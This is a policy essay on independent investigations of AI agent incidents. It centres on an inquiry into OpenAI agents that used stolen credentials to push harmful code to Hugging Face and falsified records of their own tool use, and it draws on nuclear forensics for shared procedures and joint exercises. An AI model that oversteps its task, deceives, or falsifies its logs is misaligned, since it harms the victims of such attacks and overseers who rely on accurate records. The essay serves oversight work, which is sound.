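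The extra data changed the findings. The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had successfully falsified some records of their own tool use, meaning the commands and results that appear in a transcript. They found clear cases in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, all of them small, obvious tests. But their automated search missed several known cases, and subtler falsifications would be harder to detect. The investigators also corrected a more basic mistake on that visit. They had thought a recurring word on the board referred to a project stage, but it was the name of an agent, one of the main organisers.

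### Who did the reading

A single transcript often ran to many millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the work to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when making a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

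GPT-5.6 Sol was an awkward choice of model, because about 5% of the agents in the incident were copies of it. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case an agent had used stolen credentials to submit harmful code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, but the model's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. They asked a second analysis agent to review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern. The investigators noticed no lies, but they admit they might have missed some. The US agencies' advice to cross-check with a model from another family, published seven weeks later, addresses this weakness.

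They had no access to the unreleased research model that accounted for the other 95%. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident, so that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a defensible precaution, but it meant that nobody on the inquiry could rerun the agents chiefly responsible to see how often they would join such an attack, or whether a clearer instruction would have stopped them. The inquiry could still use the transcripts to write a careful history of the incident.

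### Redaction, money and publication

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work. It could redact any other nonpublic information, which, on a strict reading, includes almost everything they discovered.

OpenAI seems to have used the power less than the wording allowed. It removed various quantities, details of how the agents' machines were reset, and some context about how the research model was trained and used. It also limited quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to thirty excerpts, compared with more than a hundred in the private version of the report, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. That reasoning is the main evidence for why the agents acted as they did, so readers have to trust the paraphrases.

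The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. The investigators could have used that statement to tell readers that something important was missing, even if OpenAI refused to let them say what. This protection is useful and easy to provide, but it depends on the judgement of the investigators, whose text OpenAI had commented on in several rounds, including on its emphasis and tone.

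METR took no fee, as usual, but accepted computing credits that the team estimates were worth about $400,000. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* explains that METR is funded by donations and that developers give it access and tokens, which it also uses for its research and engineering. The credits probably matter more as a means of control than as a gift. OpenAI decided how fast the investigators could process data, and raised the limit tenfold over the three visits. It also had to turn off the filters against cyber misuse, which had been interfering with the analysis. A less willing company could have severely slowed the inquiry without redacting anything.

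METR and Redwood published the report themselves on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its report. OpenAI had seen their drafts and drew on their findings. METR and Redwood had not seen OpenAI's report, and checking its claims was outside the scope of their work.

### The case against calling it independent

Critics of the arrangement mostly praise the three investigators and blame OpenAI. They argue that the team was much too small and had much too little time, and that it makes no sense to stop at 13 July when agents were still taking over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure. They object most strongly to OpenAI's editorial control, which let it delete what it disliked. OpenAI could also decline to invite the same people next time. The critics think it therefore got public credit for an independent investigation without submitting to one. Some want the law to compel access after serious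 incidents.

METR wrote the report before the criticism appeared, but a footnote comes close to answering it. In it, Wijk and colleagues say they knew their work might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. They say this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stand by their substantive claims.

This honest admission supports the critics more than it rebuts them. Readers can't allow for a sentence that the investigators softened of their own accord, as they can for a marked redaction. However, the report is not flattering to OpenAI. It states that over 90% of the agents active on the board when the attack began soon joined in, that many recognised they were exceeding their task, and that the investigators found no agent that tried to alert a person.

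The complaint about time is weaker than the one about scope. OpenAI twice extended a two-day visit after the investigators reported gaps in the data, which a company that only wanted a favorable report would not have done. But it never expanded the range of dates or the list of questions under investigation. The resulting report is good evidence on the seven questions but provides no evidence for or against a wider problem at OpenAI.

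### METR at Anthropic

At the end of August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it was planning an independent review with METR. On 9 September it announced a signed agreement covering the four break-ins by its models during cybersecurity tests. The terms are broader than OpenAI's in several respects. Anthropic promised METR wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and said its employees could share confidential information. The review was to last eight weeks, and the two sides could agree to extend it.

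Access beyond the incident window is the most valuable of these terms because it lets METR look for the broader pattern that the OpenAI agreement excluded. Eight weeks is also much closer to how long METR had said a full investigation might take.

The eight weeks, counted from the announcement, ended on 4 November. The next day, METR published a long report on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* makes clear that this report is separate from the inquiry into the hacking incidents.

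A company can give investigators generous access and still limit what they publish. Anthropic supplied METR with internal data over about eleven weeks, and METR called its access unprecedented. Anthropic then redacted enough to limit how precisely METR could report its estimates. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's warning that the redactions included some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would help others go faster.

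He may be right about that, but only METR and Anthropic can judge. This was handled better in an earlier case. When METR (2025) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had written about its own models, it saw what Anthropic had removed from the public version and told readers that the publicly stated reasons justified the redactions on balance. An investigator who has seen the hidden text can give such an opinion without revealing it, and a common procedure could require one every time.

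McCandlish also mentions a more permanent arrangement, *embedded evaluators*, which Anthropic has promised as part of its commitment to slow the pace of development. These are outside assessors who are already working inside the company before anything goes wrong. He thinks reviewers can form a clearer picture when they have more access. The OpenAI inquiry supports this, since its findings improved with every visit. An embedded evaluator would already know which records exist and could ask for them before staff had made a selection.

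The objection to embedding evaluators is that they depend even more on the company's goodwill. They have more to lose by annoying the company than a visiting team does, because they risk their daily work rather than their next invitation. Evaluators who share an office with the staff for months may also come to see things as the staff do. Embedded evaluators' independence will depend on the terms, above all on whether the company can remove them early and whether they can publish without its consent.

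### What separate bargains do to comparison

Inquiries like these can't easily show whether Anthropic's agents are more dangerous than OpenAI's. The 7% figure for transcripts with falsified records refers to runs that had used or mentioned the message board or shown signs of the intrusion, out of tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched. Anthropic's figure of four break-ins comes from searches that eventually covered about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. Both figures may be correct, but dividing one by the other would be meaningless.

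Differences in scope could mislead people more seriously. If METR found a broader pattern of reckless behaviour at Anthropic, readers would compare that with a report on OpenAI that mentions no such pattern. They might conclude that OpenAI's models are safer, even though the investigators at OpenAI were not allowed to determine whether such a pattern existed. The company that opened more of its records would look worse, which would give its competitors a good reason to ask for narrower terms after their own incidents.

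Using the same investigator everywhere solves only part of this, because METR can apply the same standards at each company only to the records it sees. It has worked across rivals on similar material, though. According to The Decoder, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all contributed their most capable internal models and a good deal of non-public information to METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The four companies evidently considered the commercial risk of a joint assessment acceptable.

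That was in May, before any of them had a publicly known break-in to explain. OpenAI settled its terms with METR on 29 July, eight days after disclosing the Hugging Face incident, when it already knew a good deal about what investigators were likely to find. A developer in that position will tend to resist the questions that could hurt it most. If developers set the questions, the rule for selecting transcripts and the wording of the redaction statement before the next incident, none would yet know whose records the terms would expose.

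## How experts agree procedures without a treaty: the case of nuclear forensics

Developers that want common terms in place before the next incident need a way to decide on them. Governments would take years to negotiate a treaty, and companies would be free to ignore a majority vote. Technical experts in other fields usually decide by consensus. The most useful precedent is nuclear forensics, the examination of smuggled nuclear material to find out what it is and where it came from. Since the mid-1990s, scientists and police officers from states that keep nuclear secrets from one another have agreed on how to do this work, and no treaty required them to.

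### What counts as consensus

ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, define consensus in their joint Guide 2 as general agreement, with no sustained opposition on a substantial issue from any important part of the interests concerned. The process must also try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. A note to the definition adds that consensus need not imply unanimity.

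Suppose six developers discuss a rule that each must keep its models' raw chain of thought for a year after an incident. Four are in favour and one says nothing. The sixth objects to the cost of storage, but accepts the rule when the others cut the period to six months. The six have a consensus, although only four actively wanted the rule. If the sixth had instead objected that the records would put its trade secrets at risk, and had kept objecting, there would be no consensus, because the objection is substantial and a leading developer is surely an important part of the interests concerned.

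The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, uses a looser test called *rough consensus*. RFC 7282, a 2014 memo by Pete Resnick, explains that the group has to address every objection but doesn't have to accommodate them all. If the group has understood an objection and has good reasons for going ahead anyway, the chair can declare rough consensus even though the objector is still unhappy. Five people with an unanswered technical objection can therefore hold up a proposal that a hundred support. A proposal with only five supporters can also go ahead if the hundred people who turned up to oppose it haven't engaged with the arguments. Chairs sometimes ask participants to hum instead of raising their hands, partly so that nobody is tempted to count.

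In the example, the other developers could reply that keeping a record doesn't disclose it. If the sixth developer had no answer, a chair working by rough consensus could proceed despite the objection. Under the ISO/IEC definition, the sixth could block the rule by continuing to object.

The main benefit of either version is wide acceptance. A body that can't punish anyone relies on its members to follow the rules willingly, and they are more likely to do so if they had a real chance to change the text. A majority could pass a stricter rule quickly, but it would mostly constrain the companies that voted for it.

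Working by consensus is slow because each round of objections takes time. It also weakens the wording, because the easiest way to end an objection is usually to make the sentence vaguer, so that "must keep for a year" becomes "should keep for an appropriate period". Sometimes everyone accepts a text because it requires nothing of them. A good test of a text is whether any member has to change what it does in order to comply.

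### How the nuclear group began

European police seized several batches of nuclear material in the early 1990s, after the Soviet Union broke up. In one case, Bavarian police were waiting in Munich when plutonium arrived from Moscow with a Colombian doctor who had offered it for sale. The material went to the Institute for Transuranium Elements in Karlsruhe, a European Commission laboratory that normally checked what civil nuclear plants declared. Niemeyer and Koch explain in *The Historical Evolution of Nuclear Forensics* that this work was new because the laboratory had to work out the history of smuggled material from the material itself, whereas it already knew the production date when it checked a plant's declaration.

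Koch led most of the known analyses of seized material. Niemeyer ran nuclear chemistry at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory. The laboratory hosted a conference on the subject in 1995, and more than 70 people from fourteen countries and organisations attended, including police and intelligence officers. At the end, Niemeyer's contact at the US State Department sent the scientists off to decide how to continue while everyone else took a long break. The scientists proposed a technical working group, and the conference endorsed it.

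The same official warned them not to ask permission for every step and, above all, not to let the group become an official government activity. Niemeyer says he followed this advice for the 12 years he co-chaired the group. It had no defined structure until 2003, when it formed an executive committee. It is now called the Nuclear Forensics International Technical Working Group (ITWG).

The group is informal, but participants must be qualified people affiliated with the national response organisations of states that have, or want, a nuclear forensics capability, according to *The Nuclear Forensics International Technical Working Group (ITWG)* by Garrett, Mayer and colleagues. Most are laboratory scientists, police officers or regulators. The annual meetings last three days or a little longer, and those of 2010 to 2012 each drew representatives of more than 30 nations. Russian organisations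 have hosted two, in 1996 and 2013. The organisers believe people speak more candidly at these meetings than they would at an official event.

### From a draft to a guideline

Five task groups do much of the work between meetings. In 2014 they covered evidence, guidelines, training and outreach, joint laboratory exercises, and states' records of their own nuclear material.

The evidence group's first meeting shows how a guideline starts. Blankenship and Kovács-Széles (2014), in *International Technical Working Group (ITWG)*, report that 20 volunteers from 10 nations met in St Petersburg in 2013 to consider four possible documents. They agreed to start on a document about chain of custody and a series of papers on how to examine fingerprints, DNA and similar evidence on radioactive objects. They postponed a framework for planning how to collect evidence and a checklist for planning how to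 examine it, saying both needed more discussion. Blankenship and Kovács-Széles call the examination plan the "master control" of what happens to the evidence, so the group put off the most important document and started with what its members could agree on, as bodies that work by agreement will tend to do.

The custody volunteers took over a draft that the guidelines group had begun. Legal requirements for custody vary between jurisdictions, so the volunteers focused on the fundamentals and on how to determine whether two procedures are equivalent, instead of writing a single procedure for every jurisdiction. AI developers could do the same with their logs. It is more important for an investigator to be able to tell whether Google's and OpenAI's log formats preserve the same facts than for the two companies to use the same format.

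The guidelines group then oversees a document's development and adoption. It can test a draft first, as it did when participants tried out a framework for comparing laboratory results in a joint exercise in 2009–2010. Adopted guidelines go on the group's website. Garrett and colleagues describe them as "consensus-driven" and deliberately general. They outline what to accomplish and how one might do it, without the detail of a laboratory's operating procedure. They are general partly because participants had to agree on them, but this also lets a police force with one radiation detector use the same document as a national weapons laboratory.

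### Collecting evidence at a radioactive crime scene

The ITWG approved a guideline in June 2011 on collecting evidence at contaminated crime scenes. In 2014, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published a longer guide on the same subject, *Radiological Crime Scene Management*, with Interpol and a United Nations crime research institute. ITWG participants had worked closely with the IAEA and Interpol on guidance and training in this area.

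The difficulty is that everyone at the scene wants something different. Detectives want fingerprints and documents, the laboratory wants material that nothing else has contaminated, and safety officers want people out quickly. The guide reconciles these aims roughly as follows:

1. Police secure the perimeter, and an official logs who enters, when and why.
2. A small team makes a cautious first entry to measure radiation. Safety staff use the results to mark out the hazardous area and limit how long people may stay.
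3. A photographer records the whole scene before anyone collects anything.
4. The team leader plans what to collect, how to package it and where to send it, after consulting the laboratory that will receive it.
5. Two people wearing double gloves collect each item. One puts it into a clean bag that the other holds open, without touching the outside of the bag.
6. The second person seals the bag, labels it with the same description that the photographer recorded, and puts it inside another clean bag.
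7. They wipe the outer bag and measure the wipe for contamination. If they find any, they add a third bag. They don't clean the outer bag, because cleaning might damage the evidence.
8. They measure the radiation from the bagged item and write the result on its label.
9. They change their outer gloves before collecting the next item.
10. The item leaves through a contamination checkpoint and remains under chain of custody until nobody needs it any longer.

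The gloves protect the evidence for both the laboratory and the court. If a collector carried plutonium dust from a container to a suspect's notebook, the laboratory could wrongly link the two objects, and the suspect's lawyer could argue that the police had created the link.

The ban on cleaning protects traces on surfaces, which can decide a case. At a 2014 conference in Vienna, V.P. Kuchinov of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, described an investigation in which the properties of a stolen material matched the output of two plants. Only industrial dust on the container revealed which plant had made the material, and cleaning could have destroyed that evidence.

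Wiping a surface to check for radiation may also remove fingerprints or DNA, so the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission advises officers to wipe surfaces where they are unlikely to find any. Wiping the bag, as in step 7, avoids this problem.

People's safety takes priority over evidence throughout, much as stopping the agent comes first in an AI incident. Developers should copy step 4 in particular. In early July, someone who expected to analyse the agents' behaviour might have told OpenAI's responders what the message board meant.

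### Why states with secrets took part

A state can follow all ten steps without telling anyone what is in its nuclear stockpile. But to trace a sample, investigators need to compare it with known materials, and data on those materials is much more sensitive. According to Niemeyer and Koch, the scientists at an early meeting discussed a network of experts who would each have access to their own database and might share what they learned from it.

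The ITWG later promoted *national nuclear forensics libraries*, which are collections of data or physical samples that describe the materials a country holds or has made. When asked about a seized sample, the government searches its library and can say whether the sample is consistent with its own materials, without handing over the collection.

Russia declined to set up even that kind of database. Kuchinov said that investigators rarely needed one and cited the rules on nuclear secrecy. Russian investigators consult the records of individual plants and draw conclusions about origin only when the seized material matches an archived sample. Russian experts still continued to take part in the ITWG. This flexibility kept a major nuclear power in the group, but it also meant that the group could not secure a tool it considered important.

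The ITWG also doesn't accuse anybody. Its model procedure ends with technical conclusions, which are one input in determining who was responsible. IAEA's *Establishing a Nuclear Forensic Capability* (2023) similarly treats the examination as a service to the state's own investigating authority. Dion, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Women as a Force Multiplier for Bringing Nuclear Forensic Capabilities*, describe an American training programme that taught foreign laboratories to measure and recognise materials but left attribution to each state's authorities. Even in the ITWG's joint exercises, the organisers code the results so that nobody can tell which laboratory produced them.

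States also had a selfish reason to join. Kuchinov listed exposing false charges and countering provocations as one of three tasks for nuclear forensics in Russia. When smugglers bring plutonium on a flight from Moscow, people will suspect Russia even if it denies involvement. An innocent state can use a method that foreign laboratories already accept to clear itself. Developers may come to feel the same. If an unidentified AI agent attacks a hospital, every developer whose model could have done it will want to be able to show that its model didn't.

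These procedures don't address the problem of a state that lies. If a government says a sample matches nothing in its library, the country that asked can't check. The ITWG could leave this problem unsolved because its members mostly wanted help with smugglers.

### From an informal group to official guidance

The ITWG's most influential document is its *Model Action Plan*, which covers the whole investigation from first response to laboratory analysis. Smith, Kristo and colleagues stress in *Documentation of a model action plan to deter illicit nuclear trafficking* that the plan includes collecting evidence to the required legal standards. Scientists from two American laboratories wrote up the plan for the group. Niemeyer then led a team that drafted a version for the IAEA, which published it in 2006 and acknowledged that it was based on the group's plan. The IAEA published a successor, *Nuclear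 forensics in support of investigations*, in 2015.

Going through the IAEA gave every member state a say, including states that had never sent anyone to the ITWG. Experts draft the guidance with IAEA staff, all member states have 120 days to comment, and a committee of their representatives approves the result. The guidance is not binding, but the word "should" in it indicates an international consensus that states need to take the measure or an equivalent one. *From Crime Scene to Laboratory* (Laili, Sarowi and Azman, 2026) describes laboratories that handle radioactive samples under standardised protocols based partly on international guidelines.

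The process is slow. The IAEA's first guide came out eleven years after the Livermore conference. The IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP) Revision 1* proposed updating the crime scene guide in June 2020, and the IAEA was still collecting states' comments on the update in June 2025. By contrast, the three US agencies published their ten practices for AI incidents about three months after the attack on Hugging Face, though they didn't have to negotiate with other governments.

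Informality may have helped the ITWG survive. Dion and colleagues report that the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, a partnership aimed at ministers and policy makers, was suspended in 2022 because of the conflict between Russia and Ukraine. They list the ITWG as continuing, although they don't say whether Russian experts still attend.

Nuclear forensics has relied on law as well as voluntary cooperation. K. Nederlof of the Dutch foreign ministry told the Vienna conference that after Bulgaria seized a few grams of enriched uranium in 1999, it couldn't prosecute the traffickers, because no law forbade what they had done. Many countries then changed their laws. A UN Security Council resolution in 2004 and a convention on nuclear terrorism in 2005 made such laws an international obligation. The ITWG's procedures are voluntary, but the police who use them can arrest people and seize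 what they find.

Most of the evidence that the group has succeeded comes from people who founded it or work in it. They document how widely its procedures have spread much better than whether those procedures changed the outcome of any case.

### How far the analogy holds for AI

Rivalry alone doesn't rule out a similar group for AI. The United States and Russia are more serious rivals than Anthropic and OpenAI, and their experts still agreed on procedures. But the people at ITWG meetings work for governments and don't sell competing products. Niemeyer and Koch recall that after an American team presented several new ways of dating nuclear material, another laboratory developed the same capability and reported results the following year. This was a success for the ITWG, but a developer that explained how it had traced a model's behaviour to its training might regret doing so if a competitor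 then learned to do the same.

Rough consensus would suit rival AI companies better than consensus as ISO/IEC defines it, provided that the chair works for none of them. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so the ISO/IEC definition would give each of them something close to a veto. Rough consensus can stop one company from blocking a sensible rule with a weak argument, though it can't make that company follow the rule afterwards.

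A bigger difference is who is under suspicion. Nuclear smugglers are usually outsiders, and states share an interest in catching them. The IAEA notes that nuclear forensics may reveal weaknesses in how a facility accounts for or protects its material, so an investigation can still embarrass a state. In a control incident, the source is always some developer's own model, so a developer that helps write the procedure is writing rules for investigating itself. Other AI incidents, such as those caused by a prompt injection or a shared tester's mistake, are more like smuggling because most developers benefit from finding the cause. Developers could begin with procedures for those cases, although agreeing on them would be weak evidence of how they would behave in the harder ones.

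Who holds the evidence may matter even more. A state that seizes smuggled uranium holds the evidence. Bulgaria's sample went to an American laboratory, and the country that had lost the uranium could not withhold it. After an AI incident, the company under investigation usually holds most of the evidence. The ITWG never had to work out how to obtain evidence from a suspect, so it offers no model for the access problems that outside investigators met at OpenAI. Only the affected party's own logs resemble the seized uranium, because the developer doesn't control them.

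The principle of the national library does apply to AI incidents. After Irregular's faulty test came to light, each of its customers could have searched its own transcripts for the real company's address and reported how many runs had reached it, without showing anyone a transcript. Others would have had to trust the answer, as states do. If customers lodged hashes of their transcripts with an outside party beforehand, this would reduce the need for trust.

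The last difference is in the science. Uranium-234 decays into thorium-230 at a fixed rate, with a half-life of about 245,500 years. If somebody purifies uranium and removes the thorium, new thorium starts to build up. For material that is only decades old, the age *t* follows from *R*, the number of thorium-230 atoms for each atom of uranium-234:

*t* ≈ *R* / λ, where λ = ln 2 / 245,500 ≈ 2.82 × 10⁻⁶ per year

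A ratio of 85 thorium atoms per million uranium atoms therefore gives an age of about 30 years. Any competent laboratory should get nearly the same answer, now or in 2050, and Niemeyer and Koch report excellent agreement among five laboratories that tested this method. AI has no constant like the decay rate, and a rate measured on one version of a model may not hold for the next.

Even nuclear scientists find interpretation harder than measurement. Niemeyer said he lay awake worrying that they might make good measurements and still not know what the results meant. The ITWG's early procedures could last because much of their content covered how to collect, label and pass on evidence, which does not depend on the latest theory. The equivalent rules for AI, on keeping logs, hashing weights and recording custody, could probably also last for years. Rules on how to test a model's behaviour or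 read its chain of thought would go out of date much sooner, so developers should put them in a separate document that expires after perhaps six months.

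## Joint exercises and mutual assistance

Two teams can follow the same written procedure and still disagree about what happened. For example, a procedure may require investigators to count the agents involved in an incident, but reading it won't reveal whether six teams would count the same ones. In the inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI and the outside investigators explained the agents' motives differently. They worked from different sets of transcripts, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from judgement.

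In a *joint exercise*, several organisations receive identical material about an event, work on it separately and compare their answers. If the organisers made up the event, they also know which answers are right.

### One material, many laboratories

The ITWG, the informal group of nuclear forensics experts, has run such exercises since 1999. In a *Collaborative Materials Exercise*, the organisers send samples of the same material to many laboratories, along with a fictional police case. *Nuclear Forensics International Technical Working Group (ITWG) Exercise Task Group* (Schwantes, Mayer and colleagues, 2013) explains that the samples come from real steps in making nuclear fuel. Pure laboratory standards would be easier to measure but lack the unevenness that can reveal a material's history.

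Six laboratories took part in the first exercise. The eighth ended in May 2026. It drew 27 laboratories from 26 countries and the European Commission, along with 17 law enforcement agencies, according to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2026), which helps run the series for the US government. Participants had to explain four uranium-bearing materials from two fictional crime scenes. They could also examine ordinary evidence, including shell casings, torn tape, fingerprints and chinchilla hair.

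Each laboratory reports after 24 hours, a week and two months, as IAEA guidance recommends for real cases. On the first day, police mainly need to know what the material is and whether it is dangerous. Tracing its origin takes slower methods and can wait. The staged reports also show the organisers which early conclusions hold up. AI investigators need this practice, since Anthropic had to withdraw much of its first explanation of its models' break-ins.

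A good exercise can expose the limits of a trusted method. In the fifth exercise, twenty laboratories received two uranium fuel pellets from an invented smuggling case (PNNL, 2017). Both pellets contained about 1% uranium-235. The French supplier had made them from the same powders by different processes, and one was poorly mixed. Measuring overall composition is usually among the best ways to tell nuclear materials apart, but here it showed no difference. Laboratories that examined single particles found that the poorly mixed pellet contained some grains enriched to about 4.5% and others depleted to 0.3%. An AI exercise could present a similar problem with two agents that commit the same break-in for different reasons.

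The organisers publish a summary of each exercise, but a laboratory's own results stay confidential unless it reveals them. In the fifth exercise, the laboratories appeared in print under flower names such as Peony, Dahlia and Tulip. Garrett and colleagues say this anonymity protects laboratories from anyone who might misuse the results to grade them. It presumably also makes laboratories more willing to try something new. Schwantes, Marsden and Pellegrini (2016) report in *State of practice and emerging application of analytical techniques* that laboratories in the fourth exercise used more than 30 techniques, ten of them for the first time in the series.

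Anonymity prevents a police force that reads the summary from knowing which laboratory to trust. It would also be harder to maintain among AI developers. If only six took part, each would know its own result and could guess fairly well which of the others had produced the rest. Government institutes, universities and security companies should therefore take part too, as much to make results harder to attribute as for their expertise.

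The nuclear exercises have changed how the experts work. The early rounds showed how much laboratories need databases and archived samples for comparison with seized material. Garrett and colleagues say that this and other discussions led the ITWG to set up its task group on national nuclear forensics libraries in 2009. Few participants in the first three exercises had good methods for taking conventional evidence, such as fingerprints, from radioactive objects. By the sixth exercise, nearly half of the participants could do this, according to PNNL (2022). The participating laboratories had changed by then, so practice may not explain all of the improvement.

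These exercises take a lot of time, staff and equipment. The sixth took more than two years to plan and carry out. It involved over 400 people, in 20 laboratories according to PNNL or 22 according to the IAEA's *Oral Session #4*. Garrett and colleagues note that laboratories had trouble freeing staff and equipment for voluntary work. The ninth exercise should start in autumn 2028. If AI exercises ran at that pace, participants would be practising on models that developers had already retired.

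### Scoring an answer

Laboratories in many fields score a numerical answer by its *normalised error*, which compares the size of a mistake with the uncertainty that both sides admit to:

E = (x_lab − x_ref) / √(U_lab² + U_ref²)

Here x_lab is the laboratory's result and x_ref is the reference value. Each U is an expanded uncertainty, the ± range that should contain the true value about 95% of the time. *Evaluating Inter-Laboratory Comparison Data* (Frahm and Wright, 2022) describes |E| ≤ 1 as the most common criterion for a satisfactory result.

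Suppose a team investigating an AI incident estimates that 640 ± 60 agents took part, and the reference is 700 ± 40. Then

E = (640 − 700) / √(60² + 40²) = −60 / 72.1 ≈ −0.83

The team's estimate is 60 too low, but its score is satisfactory because the stated uncertainties can account for the gap.

A weakness of the formula is that a team can improve its score by claiming to know less. Frahm and Wright found that unstable measurements had made it easier to pass comparisons of flow, temperature and pressure. The table adds two more imaginary teams to the example.

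| Team's estimate | E | Result by E | z | Result by z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 ± 60 | −0.83 | Satisfactory | −0.86 | Satisfactory |
| 640 ± 20 | −1.34 | Unsatisfactory | −0.86 | Satisfactory |
| 500 ± 300 | −0.66 | Satisfactory | −2.86 | Questionable |

The team that answered 500 ± 300 gets the best E, although its answer is nearly useless. The team that answered 640 ± 20 fails because it understated its uncertainty. That is a fair criticism, but its estimate was as close to the true value as the first team's.

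The z score in the table is one remedy. Eurachem's *Understanding PT performance assessment*, a leaflet for laboratories in such tests, explains that z is the error divided by a spread that the organisers set. The table's assumed spread is 70 agents, or 10% of the reference value. A z between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and one beyond ±3 is unacceptable. Organisers of an AI exercise should report both E, which measures how well a team knows its own uncertainty, and z, which measures whether its answer is accurate enough to be useful. Frahm and Wright favour newer criteria that also allow a verdict of "inconclusive".

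Organisers can set the reference value independently or derive it from the participants' answers, but deriving it would be risky in AI exercises. If most teams used the same model to read the transcripts, and it missed the same agents each time, their average would be wrong and an accurate team would fail.

### What AI has rehearsed so far

The US government held its first exercise with industry on AI security incidents in June 2024. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* reports that more than 50 experts spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia talking through a scenario, a format called a *tabletop exercise*. CyberScoop (2024) lists OpenAI, IBM and Palantir among the participating companies, and cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand as observers. Later that year, Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training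 models, hosted a second exercise for more than 90 people. CISA used the lessons from both exercises to write a playbook, which it says drew on about 150 specialists.

CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise* lists four main objectives, and none of them is to establish the cause of an incident from its records. Participants practised deciding what to share and how to respond together. But the first scenario was a cyberattack involving an AI system, which is a different problem from an agent that breaks its operator's limits on its own.

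Government AI institutes have come closer to the nuclear example. In November 2024 their international network announced its first joint test, in which institutes including those of the United States, Britain and Singapore tested Meta's openly released Llama 3.1 405B. Further rounds in 2025 covered several languages and then agents. The institutes were mainly studying their own methods, such as how a test's settings affect its results. Joint tests are a good way to learn whether different teams measure a model alike, but the institutes weren't trying to reconstruct something a model had already done.

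OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 and published their findings on the same day in August. Each company relaxed some of its usual safeguards for the other's tests. Anthropic looked for behaviour such as flattery and willingness to help with misuse, while OpenAI tested how well Claude models followed conflicting instructions and resisted attempts to get round their rules. The exchange is evidence that competitors can examine each other's products without a treaty or a court order. However, each company chose its own tests for models that were already public, and neither had to open its records of an embarrassing failure.

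In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA recommended that operators run drills. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a meeting of 36 experts in London in December 2025, where participants said many organisations had plans they had never tested. Staff forget their training, and procedures go out of date as models improve. A drill inside one company can fix some of this, but it can't show whether a competitor's investigators would interpret the same logs differently. The tabletop exercises, the institutes' joint tests and the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic didn't test that either, because none of them had rival developers each explain the same incident from the same records.

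### An exercise without anyone's secrets

The ITWG faced the same obstacle when it wanted to rehearse the use of national libraries, since states would not bring data about their own nuclear material to an exercise. Borgardt and Wong's *Galaxy Serpent* describes an exercise of the same name that avoided the problem. The organisers took published measurements of spent fuel from commercial reactors and renamed the reactors after moons of Saturn. Each team received data on three reactors and had three to four weeks to build a model library. The organisers then announced a fictional seizure of fuel and asked each team whether the fuel matched anything in its library.

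Eighteen teams took part between January 2013 and April 2014. About 75% reached the right answer and none reported a wrong one, although the teams that didn't finish may have been the ones that were struggling. Even a basic library was enough for useful results. The organisers provided an anonymous discussion forum, but few teams used it, partly because they were working at different speeds.

*Galaxy Serpent* later switched to invented data. *Exercising National Nuclear Forensics Libraries* describes how, for the third version, Marks, Fitzgerald and colleagues built records of uranium ore concentrate that imitated real measurements. *Results from the third Galaxy Serpent tabletop exercise* reports that the teams also had to deal with missing data, as they would in a real case.

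An AI exercise could work in much the same way:

1. A government institute builds a sealed network of invented companies, with no route to the internet. Their web addresses end in ".example", which nobody can register, so the organisers can't repeat Irregular's mistake of choosing a real company's domain.
2. The institute runs several hundred agents on an openly released model. No developer has to contribute its own model, reasoning or tests.
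3. The organisers plant a cause. Half the agents might get an impossible task and half a possible one, with everything else the same. If 20% of the first group break out and only 2% of the second, the organisers know that the impossible task made a difference.
4. They collect the transcripts, network logs and victims' logs, and save an untouched copy. Then they spoil the other copy by deleting some transcripts, setting one machine's clock wrong and falsifying the results of a few commands.
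5. Every team gets the spoiled copy. After a day, it reports whether anything is still going on and whom to warn. After a week, it reports who did what and when, and after a month, why.
6. Teams can request further records, but they have to name the ones they want. The organisers note who asked for what.
7. The organisers compare the answers with the untouched copy, tell each team its own score and publish the rest under code names.

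A second package should contain a break-in that an outsider caused through hidden instructions. An investigator who concludes that both packages show a control incident needs to learn to distinguish the two kinds of incident.

The exercise would have to be small. The outside investigators at OpenAI used computing credits worth roughly $400,000 on about 1,300 very long transcripts, so 200 shorter ones would be a more sensible start. The organisers could produce a new package every six months or so. They could begin before there is an agreement on real investigations, as seismologists did when they held joint trials years before the nuclear test-ban treaty.

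The exercise would leave some things untested. An openly released model may behave differently from the unreleased ones that caused most of the trouble in 2026. Planting a cause shows what made a break-in more likely, but not what any one agent was "thinking". An invented incident also can't show whether a competitor would hand over real records. The exercise would still show whether the teams could agree once they had the records, which seems worth finding out before any dispute over access.

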